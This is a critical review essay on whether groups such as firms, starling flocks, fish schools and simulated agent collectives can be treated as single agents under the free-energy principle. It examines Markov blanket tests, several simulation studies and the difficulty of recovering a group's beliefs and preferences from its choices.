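In the earlier ring of four Gaussian variables, the sensory and active variables together give a density of 1. Without the active variable, the inside and outside share 0.311 units of information, of which 0.033 remain once the sensory variable is known. The density is then

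1 − 0.033 / 0.311 ≈ 0.89

A strict test would show only that the three recorded variables contain no blanket between inside and outside. The score also shows that the sensory variable accounts for most of the connection.

The formula handles synergy poorly. Synergy is information available only from two sources taken together. For example, a landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is set at random, you can work out the position of one switch from the light and the other switch together, but not from either alone. If the switches are the inside and the outside and the light is the blanket, the formula's denominator is zero and its numerator is 0.693. Possati adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the score about −693,000, and then limits scores to between 0.001 and 0.999. The reported density is therefore 0.001,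 which doesn't show that the supposed blanket created the dependence between the switches. Two departments could get the same score for the same reason if their decisions look unrelated until someone sees their combined effect.

Possati's algorithm also needs a candidate boundary before it can calculate anything. For each point, it treats everything within one radius as inside, everything between that radius and a larger one as the blanket, and everything further away as outside. Sorting by distance is reasonable for particles in space, but people who work closely together in a firm may be on different continents.

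Possati's interpretation of the score is harder to accept than the score itself. He writes that when density is 1, the inside and outside are not coupled in a way that allows inference, and an agent stops reducing its free energy. But the ring has a density of 1, and its inside still carries 0.311 units of information about its outside, all of it available through the blanket. So a complete blanket has no leaks, but information can still pass through it. Like Sakthivadivel's index, the score doesn't measure agency, and Possati himself thinks that agents do best with a boundary firm enough to preserve their structure but open enough to let them learn.

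### A firm and a flock

The table applies the five conditions to an established manufacturing firm and a flock of starlings. The verdicts are judgements based on how firms and flocks usually work, and measurements could overturn them.

| Condition | Firm | Flock |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on expected outcomes** | Probably passes. It compares budgets and forecasts, and can respond to news of events that have not yet affected it. | Probably fails. Birds may anticipate individually, but following neighbours could explain the flock's turns without any comparison of routes. |
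| **Is a strange particle** | Fails. Minutes and order books tell insiders what the firm has done before the outside world reacts. | Probably fails. Inner birds see the outer birds turn, so the flock's actions affect its inside directly. |
| **Produces itself and is precarious** | Partly passes. It recruits, trains and replaces its staff, but courts and the state maintain some of what holds it together. | Fails. The flock disperses if the birds stop following each other, but each bird can fly on alone. |
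| **Has a history of selection** | Partly passes. Unsuccessful firms close and others copy successful ones, though not very exactly. | Fails as a group. Selection may have favoured birds that flock, but flocks do not leave offspring flocks. |
| **Has a high blanket density** | Uncertain, perhaps moderate. Many employees deal with outsiders, often through channels that nobody records. | Possibly high. If birds respond only to near neighbours, the outer birds screen off the inner ones, unless all of them can see the same hawk. |

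Acting on expected outcomes, self-production and a history of selection all favour the firm over the flock. Strangeness excludes both groups, but it excludes the firm because it keeps good records, which is an odd reason to deny that something is an agent. Density might rank the flock above the firm.

### What the blanket still contributes

Bruineberg and colleagues suspected that the assumptions people add to the free-energy principle "may in the end be doing all of the interesting work". The table offers some support for this. A researcher can ask whether a group compares possible futures, renews itself or has a history of selection without mentioning a Markov blanket. The only two conditions that do not favour the firm, strangeness and density, depend on a blanket.

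Proponents can reasonably answer that the blanket is still useful when a further condition is needed to identify agents. Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, accepts that philosophical conclusions need further assumptions, and points out that many other theories of mind also take a boundary between system and environment for granted. In his view, the free energy principle provides a clear way to describe the same internal states both as physical states that change over time and as beliefs about what lies outside. Van Es and Kirchhoff similarly want to keep the blanket formalism and express precarious self-production within it. On this approach, the added condition separates agents from pebbles, and the blanket helps to specify what the agent believes and what those beliefs are about.

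To conclude that the purchasing team foresaw a shortage, a researcher has to know what information had reached it when it placed the order. Suppose one of the buyers has a friend at the supplier, who mentioned by telephone that deliveries had already stopped. The early order would look like foresight to anyone who had only the team's official records, although the team was reacting to a shortage that had already begun. The call would also create a dependence between the team and the supplier that the recorded messages could not explain. A check for conditional independence, given the full history of those messages, could detect such calls if they happened often enough. The check can't show that the team plans, but it can rule out one of the most likely reasons for wrongly concluding that it does.

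## Testing whether interacting agents form a larger one

Each buyer on the purchasing team also has a Markov blanket. If the team is an agent under the free-energy principle, its blanket has to come from the buyers' blankets. Proponents have described how this could happen and have simulated cells, simple searchers and birds to show a larger agent emerging. But in most of these simulations, the programmers supplied much of the larger agent themselves.

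### From the members' blankets to the group's

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* constructs a group's blanket from its members' outward-facing sensory and active states. For the purchasing team, these states include the emails that buyers send to suppliers and the delivery notices that buyers receive.

Everything between the members becomes internal to the team. This includes their private thoughts, their conversations and the shared spreadsheet in which they record orders. The spreadsheet is external to each buyer, who can only read it and type into it, but it is internal to the team. One buyer's thoughts reach another's by this route:

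thoughts of buyer 1 → what she types → spreadsheet → what buyer 2 reads → thoughts of buyer 2

Groups can also overlap. If a buyer from the purchasing team sits on the firm's safety committee, what she says there is internal communication for the committee but communication with outsiders for the purchasing team. *A Matter of Time* also allows for partly overlapping blankets within an organism.

To describe the team as a single agent, a researcher also has to coarse-grain it. Ramstead and colleagues described this in 2021 as alternating between two operations, grouping and reduction. Grouping sorts the states into "particles", each with its own blanket, according to which states influence which. Reduction then drops the particles' internal states and any combination of blanket states that dies away quickly, so only the slow combinations carry over to the next level. *Parcels and particles*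 (2020) applies the procedure to the brain and relates it to the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to describe a system at different scales.

Suppose two blanket states, x and y, each decay towards zero but also pull each other along:

dx/dt = −x + 0.9y

dy/dt = −y + 0.9x

Their average decays at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the difference between them decays at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. After two units of time, 82 per cent of the average remains, but only 2 per cent of the difference. Reduction therefore keeps the average and discards the difference.

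This step may not preserve a boundary found at one level. In the earlier ring of four variables, the total of the sensory and active variables separated inside from outside only because each side depended equally on both. If an average left out something both sides respond to, the two sides would no longer be independent given that average, so researchers have to check for conditional independence again at every level.

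### Three conditions for a collective agent

According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, a set of agents can be described as one larger agent if it meets three conditions. The paper is an argument addressed to engineers. It uses a team of football robots as its example and presents no benchmark comparisons.

One condition is that members influence each other only through their blankets. This is supposed to ensure that the outward-facing states separate the group's interior from the outside world. But critics of the free-energy principle have shown that a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee conditional independence, so the condition secures less than the paper suggests. It also covers only the links between members, so outside influences can still bypass the group's boundary. For example, two traders might affect each other only through the price of wheat. Each trader's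 blanket is intact, but every other trader in the market also moves the price. If the price is inside the group, outsiders act directly on the group's interior, and if it is outside, no internal channel connects the two traders.

The members' own thinking must also be faster than their influence on each other. This separation of time scales lets a few slow averages stand in for the details. Suppose a member who receives a message moves towards a settled view, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every hour. If messages arrive every five hours, less than 1 per cent of the distance is left when the next one comes. If they arrive hourly, 37 per cent is left, and a description that assumes settled views will be wrong much of the time. The members of a string quartet adjust to each other within a fraction of a second, probably before any of them has settled on anything.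 The condition therefore suits a slow committee better than a quartet, although many people would say the quartet acts more as a unit.

Finally, the group as a whole needs a steady state for the split into climbing and circulating flow to apply to it. Each member can have a steady state even if the group does not. In the example with x and y, either variable would settle down if left alone, but raising their mutual influence from 0.9 to 1.2 makes their average grow at a rate of 0.2 instead of shrinking. A growing start-up also lacks a steady state, as does a team whose project has an end date.

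When all three conditions hold, the group's internal and active states move towards more probable states in the same way as a single agent's. The result has the same limits as it does for a single agent, because the conditions don't require the group to plan or have a goal. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about networks of digital twins, which are software models that track physical devices. It presents conditions under which the twins behave as a single agent at each level by exchanging beliefs over wireless links, without central coordination. Engineers divide this network so that it can draw inferences in real time, so they already know where the boundaries are, whereas someone testing an unfamiliar group has to find them.

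### Cells that expect to form a boundary

Kirchhoff and colleagues left it to separate simulations to show that nested blankets can form. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) simulated sixteen cells that could move and release chemical signals, which faded with distance. Each cell could become an internal, active or sensory cell. It inferred its type from the signals it sensed, then released that type's signal and moved to wherever its sensations best matched its expectations.

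All the cells had the same expectations about which types exchange signals:

| A cell of this type | expects signals from |
|---|---|
| **Internal** | internal and active cells |
| **Active** | internal, active and sensory cells |
| **Sensory** | active and sensory cells |

The cells arranged themselves with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Nobody had specified the number of cells of each type or their positions. This is an improvement on the earlier eight-cell simulation, in which every cell had a model of the finished body plan. Small random changes to the starting positions did not affect the result, but changes to how quickly signals faded or how easily cells moved did, and some settings produced more than one internal cell. Cells that started too far from the final arrangement could fail to form a boundary.

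The table of expectations, however, describes a Markov blanket. Internal and sensory cells expect no signals from each other, so an arrangement that satisfies every cell has to keep them apart. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their method as "explicitly writing down a Markov blanket in these priors". They assume that natural selection supplied the expectations, and don't suggest that every group of cells that minimises free energy would organise itself this way. Suppose a firm told its recruits that some of them would do the accounts, some would manage and some would sell, and that accountants and salespeople never talk to each other. The recruits might work out for themselves who does what, but if an observer then found managers standing between the accountants and the salespeople, that separation would be a result of the firm's instructions.

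The simulation also contains nothing outside the group of cells. Each cell's surroundings are the other cells, and Palacios and colleagues say that the ensemble as a whole has no external states. The arrangement therefore separates the internal cell from the sensory cells, but the group has nothing beyond the sensory cells to be independent of, sense or act on.

Palacios and colleagues then simulated sixteen groups of sixteen cells. Each cell now had expectations about its role within its group and about its group's role among the others, based on the same table. The groups formed a similar layered pattern. Cells settled on their local roles quickly and on their group's role much more slowly, giving the separation of time scales that the theory requires. To save computing time, they simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average. This assumption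 rules out the groups organising themselves differently, which is one of the main ways a larger agent could fail to form.

The simulations show that members who all expect a boundary can build one, and that the same expectations can produce boundaries at two levels. They are weak evidence that a boundary would form among members who share some other expectation or whose expectations differ from one another.

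### Two searchers and a shared target

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, 2021) criticise earlier simulations in which the collective behaviour was a "predestination", because the modellers either wrote it into the members' expectations or gave the members no environment except each other. They wanted to see whether group-level inference would arise from abilities that members might plausibly have for their own benefit.

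The model has two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither knows where it is. Each has a chemical sensor that gives a yes-or-no signal, and each can move one cell at a time. One agent has a good sensor, with a sensitivity of 0.99, and the other has a poor one, at 0.05. Each agent has two targets, one shared and one of its own.

Kaufmann and colleagues varied two abilities, theory of mind and goal alignment. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes or wants. Here, it let the agent with the poor sensor use its partner's movements as evidence about its own position. With goal alignment, both agents dropped their private targets and pursued only the shared one. The researchers ran each combination 180 times.

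| Condition | Agent with the poor sensor | System as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither ability** | Slow and inaccurate | Agents chose the shared and private targets about equally often |
| **Theory of mind only** | Faster than with neither ability | No apparent improvement |
| **Goal alignment only** | Slower than with theory of mind only | Better than in both conditions above |
| **Both abilities** | Clearly improved | Best result |

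The "system" in the last column is not a pair of agents. It consists of many copies of the pair, each in a separate environment, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat the positions of all these agents as the system's belief. Its free energy is low when the agents are where the system's generative model expects them. In a simplified version, suppose the model expects nine agents in ten to be at the shared target. If half of them are there, the divergence between the actual and expected distributions is

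0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.511

If all the agents are at the shared target, the score is ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105. Telling every agent to go there will improve the score.

In the condition with goal alignment only, neither agent used any information about the other, yet the system's free energy was clearly lower than at baseline. Two strangers given the same address would produce the same improvement. Even with theory of mind, the influence went one way, because the agent with the good sensor always ignored its partner. A fall in group-level free energy is therefore evidence that the members form a group only if researchers also show that the fall depends on the members' interaction.

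Kaufmann and colleagues say that the collective inference arises without outside constraints or incentives, but also that they assigned the shared goals from outside for simplicity. They leave the system's actions undefined, so the model covers group-level perception at most. They hope later versions will let shared goals develop on their own and let the system act on its environment.

Theory of mind helped the agent with the poor sensor find a target, but it didn't help the system, because the agent was as likely to find its private target as the shared one. This result follows less directly from the set-up than the others. Members who become better at understanding each other may only become better at pursuing their own ends.

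### A hundred birds on a grid

*What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025) comes closer to a test. The birds have no expectations about a group boundary, and the study looks for signs that the flock knows something its members don't.

The simulation has 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid, one per cell, so a flock is a patch of birds with the same heading rather than a cluster in open space. At each step, a bird observes the headings of its eight nearest neighbours and chooses one of four headings for itself by minimising expected free energy. Its generative model includes versions of three rules from computer graphics, which favour matching the neighbours' direction, avoiding collisions and staying close. All the birds have the same model, which contains no representation of a flock. They start with random headings and gradually line up.

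Maisto and colleagues report that a Markov blanket forms around the flock during the first six steps, with some birds serving as internal states, others as sensory or active states, and the rest remaining outside. They take this as a formal characterisation of joint agency. How much the result supports that conclusion depends on how they identified the blanket.

They began by linking every two birds that had the same heading at least once during the period, with a weight A_jk equal to the number of steps on which birds j and k agreed. From these weights they formed the matrix

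L = D − A

where D is a diagonal matrix containing each bird's total weight. They then calculated the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the Fiedler vector. It gives each bird a score, and birds with strong links tend to get similar scores. Birds with clearly positive scores became the inside and birds with clearly negative scores the outside. Birds with scores near zero became the blanket, with a cut-off that typically captured the 10 to 20 per cent of birds closest to zero. A blanket bird counted as active if it had stronger links to the inside, and as sensory if it had stronger links to the outside.

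This is a standard way of dividing a network into two communities, but it never tests for conditional independence. The links also measure agreement instead of influence, so two birds in opposite corners of the grid can have a strong link without ever observing each other. And because the cut-off is a percentage, the method finds a blanket whether or not there is a flock. If the birds chose their headings at random for six steps, about 82 per cent of pairs would agree at least once, and the method would almost certainly divide the birds into an inside, an outside and a blanket of 10 to 20 birds.

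It also fails when the flock is perfectly aligned. If all 100 birds had the same heading on all six steps, every pair would have the same weight, and every way of spreading the scores around zero would be equally good. The boundary would then depend on arbitrary details of the software.

A real blanket does exist in this simulation, but it follows from purely local influence, as in the ring of twelve agents, and has nothing to do with flocking. Any three-by-three block of birds far enough from the edge of the grid is surrounded by a ring of 16 birds and then a ring of 24, which leaves 51 outside. Birds observe only their immediate neighbours, so given the complete history of both rings, the nine birds inside provide no further information about the 51 outside. One ring isn't enough, because the birds in it respond to both sides, as the lamp did to its two switches. The blanket exists from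 the first step, when all the headings are random, and even around blocks whose birds never agree.

### What the flock knows about the predator

Maisto and colleagues also tested how the flock responds to a predator. The predator appears for one step at a random place at step 5, when the birds are still fairly disordered, and for one step at a new random place at step 35, when a large flock has formed. Birds that sense it become "stressed" for two steps and flee in random directions. Their neighbours become stressed in turn, and each bird is then immune to further alarms for ten steps.

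Maisto and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 60 steps each and left out 32 in which stress from the first attack had not died down before the second. After the first attack, the birds' alignment kept increasing briefly before it fell. After the second, it fell sooner and faster, although stress spread by the same rule both times. They suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock.

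A simpler explanation is that a flock has more alignment to lose. Two birds with random headings agree a quarter of the time. Suppose an alarm randomises the headings in a fifth of neighbouring pairs. If 90 per cent of pairs agreed beforehand, overall agreement falls by 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 13 percentage points. If only 40 per cent agreed, it falls by 3 points, which birds still lining up elsewhere on the grid can easily offset. The difference between the attacks would then appear even if the flock transmitted information no better than the disordered birds.

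The study's main result concerns synergy. For this analysis there were 1,000 runs, and Maisto and colleagues reduced the predator's position to one of four quarters of the grid. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs of birds, they asked how much the two headings revealed about the predator's position. With their definitions, the formula for synergy simplifies to

synergy = I(both headings; position) − the larger of I(heading 1; position) and I(heading 2; position)

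where I is mutual information. Even unrelated data produce some apparent synergy in a finite sample, here roughly 0.02 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Maisto and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the predator's positions 500 times and comparing the real values with the middle 90 per cent of the shuffled ones.

Single birds' headings revealed no more about the predator's position than chance would allow, and neither did the information that two birds had in common. Averaged over all pairs, synergy exceeded chance only for the second attack. It peaked shortly after the predator appeared, declined and then partly recovered. The result also depended on the distance between the birds:

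| Distance between the birds | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| **1 cell** | Above chance | Above chance |
| **3 cells** | Not above chance | Above chance |
| **5 cells** | Not above chance | Above chance |
| **7 cells** | Not above chance | Not above chance |

Maisto and colleagues conclude that the flock has implicit collective knowledge of where the predator is. The measurement seems sound, and the pattern is what one would expect if alignment were responsible for it. But the analysis covers pairs of birds, including pairs outside the flock, and does not measure what the flock as a whole encodes.

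This kind of synergy also doesn't require an agent. Imagine a field of wheat that leans in one of four directions, depending on the day's wind. A dog runs through one quarter of the field and leaves each stalk there pointing in one of those directions at random. You can't tell from one stalk where the dog went, because the wind could have bent it that way. But if two stalks from the same quarter point in different directions, the dog must have been there. If all four wind directions are equally likely, and the dog is equally likely to run through any quarter, the two stalks have a synergy of 0.342 nats about the dog's position, out of a possible 1.386. If the wind didn't line up the stalks, the synergy would be zero.

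The same explanation may apply to the birds. The flock's direction varies from run to run, so one bird's heading is uninformative by itself, but when two birds that would normally align head in different directions, it is a sign that the alarm has reached them. This would explain why synergy was stronger once a flock had formed, and why only adjacent birds showed it earlier, when alignment was still local. It could also explain why synergy disappeared at seven cells, if aligned patches rarely extended that far.

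Knowing something usually also means being able to use the information, and the flock in this simulation could hardly do that. Each bird sees only its neighbours, so it cannot compare its heading with that of a bird five cells away. Stress spreads regardless of the birds' headings, so information in the headings cannot make the alarm travel faster. Knowing the predator's position would not help either, because stressed birds flee in random directions and the predator vanishes after one step without catching anything. A better test would let the predator stay and hunt, and let the birds choose which way to flee. Among flocks of the same size and alignment, those with more synergy should then lose fewer birds.

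*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) similarly criticizes recent attempts to treat a flock as an agent for relying on statistical signs of joint computation without identifying a generative model that belongs to the group. The paper instead starts with a model for a whole school of fish, which yields a belief about which way the water gets darker, and proposes that the school's movements carry out the inference. Unlike a synergy score, the model implies what the school should believe given what its members have sensed, so the proposal can be shown to be wrong.

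## Recovering the beliefs and preferences of a group from its behaviour

Two purchasing teams can have the same boundary but different preferences. Suppose both exchange the same kinds of messages with the same suppliers, but one tries to keep costs down while the other tries never to run out of stock. If prices double, the first team will probably wait and the second will probably order anyway. We can't predict this difference from the Markov blanket alone, but we could predict it from a generative model fitted to each team's past orders, because the model includes the team's expectations and preferences. We can then test the model by comparing its predictions with later orders.

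Psychologists already model how individuals form beliefs and choose actions, and they fit each model by finding the parameter values that best reproduce the person's recorded choices. To apply this method to a group, a researcher treats the group's sensory states as its observations and its active states as its actions, and ignores what the members say to each other.

### One gambler made of many

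Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, tried this on a simulated group playing a three-armed bandit, a gambling task in which the group pulls one of three arms each turn. One arm wins 80 per cent of the time and the other two win 20 per cent of the time each. Waade and colleagues built the group's boundary by hand. A sensory agent copies each outcome and passes it to the internal agents, each internal agent votes for an arm, and an active agent turns the votes into a choice. In most of the experiments, the chance that the group chooses an arm equals that arm's share of the votes.

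The groups had 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents. Every internal agent knew the win rates from the start, and in all but one experiment they all wanted to win. Waade and colleagues treated the group as a single gambler. They gave it a generative model of the same form as the internal agents' models, with the same beliefs and preferences, and estimated only its action precision.

Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, describe the software behind the study, in which action precision enters at the last step. Planning gives each arm k a probability w_k, and the agent's action precision α then determines how closely it follows that plan:

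chance of choosing arm k = w_k^α / (w₁^α + w₂^α + w₃^α)

Suppose planning gives the best of three arms a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. An agent picks the best arm a third of the time if its action precision is 0, 83 per cent of the time if it is 0.5, and 98 per cent of the time if it is 1.

To estimate α from a record of choices, Waade and colleagues started with a broad half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 4, which excluded negative values and slightly favoured small ones. They then used Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many possible values of α. This method draws a value more often if that value was more probable under the prior and explains the choices better. They took the median of the draws as their estimate.

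Waade and colleagues checked the method on single agents whose precision they knew. It recovered values between 0 and 1 well, but above 1 the estimates clustered around 2 or 4, whatever the true value. In the example above, an agent with a precision of 1 makes about 20 mistakes in a thousand choices, and an agent with a precision of 2 usually makes none. An agent with a precision of 4 makes none either, so the last two agents' records usually look the same. The estimate then depends mostly on the prior. If the choices rule out every value below 2 but can't distinguish between higher ones, the median of the remaining prior is about 4.1. They therefore kept the members' average precision between 0 and 1.

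### Four ways to run the group

When all the members had the same precision, the group necessarily had that precision too, because the active agent's choice is in effect a randomly selected member's vote. Waade and colleagues expected this result and used it to confirm that the method works.

In another experiment, the members differed in precision, and the group's precision rose with their average, but more slowly. Waade and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Their method of generating the members' values put more members below the average than above it, and raising the precision of an already precise member hardly changes its votes. The second effect can be large. If half the members choose at random and the other half have a precision of 1, the average is 0.5, but in the example above the group picks the best arm only 66 per cent of the time, like a single agent with a precision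 of 0.29.

The voting rule made a bigger difference. When the active agent always chose the arm with the most votes, the group's precision rose much faster than the members', and larger groups gained more. Suppose each member picks the best arm half the time, which corresponds to a precision of about 0.15. With ties broken at random, a group of four picks the best arm 59 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. The larger group's precision is about 1.4, which is beyond the range that the method can recover.

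Finally, Waade and colleagues gave the members different preferences, ranging from strongly wanting wins to strongly wanting losses. The group's estimated precision fell sharply because the members' votes now contradicted each other. Larger groups gave more consistent estimates, since opposing preferences were more likely to balance out.

These results show that a group-level setting can differ greatly from the members' settings, and that the difference can come from how the group counts votes. They are weaker evidence that the group has beliefs. The members already know the win rates and always reach the arm they choose, so earlier outcomes should not affect their votes. A model with no beliefs or preferences, only a fixed chance of picking the best arm, should therefore fit the group's choices equally well. Waade and colleagues did not compare their model with any rival because they considered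 it suited to the task and standard in the field. Nehrer and colleagues say the software makes such comparisons easy, including with simple learning models from outside active inference.

### Different groups, same choices

The experiment with varied preferences shows that one record of behaviour can have several explanations. Suppose half the members always vote for the best arm, and the other half want to lose and split their votes equally between the other two. The group then chooses the three arms 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time. A group whose members all want to win but choose carelessly, with a precision of 0.15, makes choices in the same proportions. An observer who sees only the group's outcomes and choices can't tell the two groups apart. Because Waade and colleagues gave their single gambler a fixed preference for winning, their method could only record the first group's division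 as noise.

They also note that random choices could come from a group with no preference between winning and losing, or from one with strong preferences and an action precision near zero. Their model has a separate precision for plans, which affects behaviour in much the same way as action precision when the agent has no habits.

Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. A group that keeps pulling the first arm may want to win and believe that this arm usually wins, or it may want to lose and believe that this arm usually loses. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) relates this to the complete class theorem, which states that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats across the board) is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs. The paper notes that this combination need not be unique.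 It considers the problem resolved "in one sense" by active inference, which replaces costs with beliefs about which states the agent will visit. That leaves one thing to estimate instead of two. But a researcher still needs to know whether the group would switch to another arm if that arm started winning instead, and can't tell this from the choices already recorded.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Ng and Russell's paper introducing the problem in 2000 already acknowledged it, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial solution that always fits: set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. For the group that chooses the arms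 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time, the rewards are

ln 0.5 = −0.69, ln 0.25 = −1.39 and ln 0.25 = −1.39

A standard formula for noisy choice turns these rewards back into exactly the observed percentages. On this account, the group likes the first arm and doesn't care about winning. To distinguish this account from one based on wins, someone could move the high win rate to the second arm and tell the group. The group should switch if it wants wins and stay if it likes the first arm.

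It helps to observe a group in more than one environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The proof assumes that the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that if the agent's degree of rationality is also unknown, neither observing it in more environments nor preferring the simplest explanation solves the problem. They conclude that researchers need additional assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observations alone can't provide.

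The bandit study makes an assumption of this kind by using a prior that excludes negative values of action precision. A group with negative precision favours the actions it rates worst, so a group that prefers losses and has a precision of −0.5 makes the same choices as one that prefers wins equally strongly and has a precision of 0.5. The assumption is sensible, but no record of choices could confirm it, because the two groups behave identically in every version of the task.

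Active inference has its own version of the problem. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, attributes any unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the agent's model, not to the way the agent makes decisions. A poor fit therefore never counts against the assumption that the agent minimises expected free energy. In *Computational psychiatry*, Friston grants that the complete class theorem could seem to permit Bayesian "just so" stories about any choice, but he finds it useful because clinicians can describe each patient by the prior beliefs that would make the patient's behaviour optimal. The same method could be used to compare groups on one task with a single agreed model, though it wouldn't show that the model is correct.

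A model whose form is fixed in advance can still fail to fit the data. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) reports that three active inference models all fitted poorly when applied to choices generated by simple learning rules that involve no Bayesian beliefs. Simpler models also decisively outperformed the most elaborate of the three when a simpler process had generated the data, which suggests that the elaborate model was not flexible enough to imitate everything. The ambiguity therefore doesn't make fitting pointless, but it is a reason to test specific models against each other and in changed conditions.

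### A group model derived on paper

A researcher who knows exactly how the members work may be able to derive the group's model mathematically instead of estimating it. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* for a network whose members each signal either "up" (+1) or "down" (−1). The title refers to spin glasses, which are physical models of many interacting magnets.

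Each member sees its neighbours' signals and assumes that a single hidden state, also up or down, causes all of them. Its belief that the hidden state is up is

P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

where Δ is the number of neighbours signalling up minus the number signalling down, γ is how reliable the member considers its neighbours, and ζ is its initial leaning. A member with no leaning and γ = 0.5 that sees three neighbours up and one down has Δ = 2, so its belief in "up" is 0.88. It then signals up with a probability of 0.88. Heins and colleagues gave each member a preference for signalling its own estimate of the hidden state, so members in effect broadcast their beliefs.

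If the members update one at a time, the network settles into a steady state in which the probability of any pattern of signals is proportional to

exp(γ × (linked pairs that agree − linked pairs that disagree) + ζ × (ups − downs))

This is the same distribution as in a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that can make inferences. To make an inference, someone fixes the signals of certain members as data, and the others then sample from the correct posterior given those data. For example, if three members are in a line, with γ = 0.5 and no leanings, and the first is fixed at "up", the third signals up 61 per cent of the time, as the group's model implies, even though it never sees the first. The result also holds when members give different neighbours different weights. The strength of the connection between two units of the Boltzmann machine is then twice the reliability that the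 corresponding members assign to each other.

The derivation requires no fitting and leaves no doubt about which group model is correct. But it depends on several conditions, and Heins and colleagues call it "very fragile". Any two members must consider each other equally reliable, whereas a trainee usually trusts a manager's figures more than the manager trusts the trainee's. Each member must also use the model described above, in which one hidden state causes all its neighbours' signals. If a member assumes a separate hidden state for each neighbour, the result no longer holds.

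The group's model also depends on the order in which its members update, even when their beliefs and preferences stay the same. Two linked members with γ = 0.5 agree 73 per cent of the time if they take turns. If they update simultaneously, each responds to the other's previous signal, and in the long run they agree only half the time.

Even when all the conditions hold, the group only infers a pattern of signals, without acting on an environment. Heins and colleagues describe this higher level as passive and "not an active inference agent", which they say conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active inference agents at every level. Their network therefore shows that a group of agents can carry out inference without forming a larger agent that acts on the result.

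### A school that finds the shade

A simulated school of fish acts on its environment. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins simulates golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water, using a model based on one that Berdahl and colleagues published in 2013. No fish in the model estimates which way the water gets darker. Each fish swims faster in brighter light, lines up with its neighbours, moves towards them and avoids collisions. When one side of the school enters darker water, the fish there slow down, and the others turn as they follow their neighbours. This lets the school track a moving patch of shade.

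The inference that Heins attributes to the school is about the darkness gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the water gets darker. The observations in the school's generative model are differences in speed:

difference in speed ≈ κ × gradient × difference in position

Heins treats κ as known. It is negative because fish slow down in the dark. Suppose κ is −2 and two fish are 10 units apart on an east–west line. If the eastern fish is slower by 1 unit of speed, darkness increases towards the east by 0.05 per unit of distance. The pair provides no information about how darkness changes from north to south, so the estimate needs at least one more fish that isn't on the same line. The method makes an estimate for each of four overlapping patches of the school and combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

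Heins simulated schools of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 fish, with 64 runs at each size. He measured accuracy as the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true gradient at the school's centre, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The average was 0.97 for schools of 64 and 0.54 for schools of 256, equivalent to errors of about 14 and 57 degrees. A single estimate fits a large school less well because the gradient points in different directions across the water it covers. Within patches, the averages for different school sizes ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

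The accuracy shows that the fish's speeds and positions contain good information about the gradient, as expected, because the program sets each fish's speed according to the local light. One could do a similar calculation with sixty-four drifting light meters, which nobody would call an agent.

The estimates' stated uncertainty was also too small in large schools. If it were right, the squared error divided by the estimated variance would average 1. Within patches, this ratio rose above 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128, so typical errors were about 1.7 times as large as the stated uncertainty implied. This was partly because the patches overlap and count some fish twice. In schools of 64, assigning each fish to only one patch lowered the ratio from 1.84 to 0.91 in a simplified version of the method. But for the school as a whole the ratio fell only from about 16 to 10, and regions that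 should have contained the true gradient 95 per cent of the time did so 53 per cent of the time.

As a control, Heins shuffled the recorded speeds among neighbouring fish and repeated the calculation for schools of 64. The cosine for the whole school dropped from 0.971 to 0.006, so the estimate depends on which fish is moving at which speed. The control rules out some ways the estimate could have been right by accident, but it doesn't test whether the school itself uses the information, because Heins shuffled only the data given to the estimator and left the fish's movements unchanged.

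Evidence about a school's beliefs and preferences has to come from its behaviour. Heins predicted each school's next heading by combining the estimated gradient with the previous direction of travel. The predictions matched the actual movements better than shuffled directions did, most clearly in small schools. Predicting that each school would keep going the same way would also beat shuffled directions, so a comparison with that simpler rule would be more informative.

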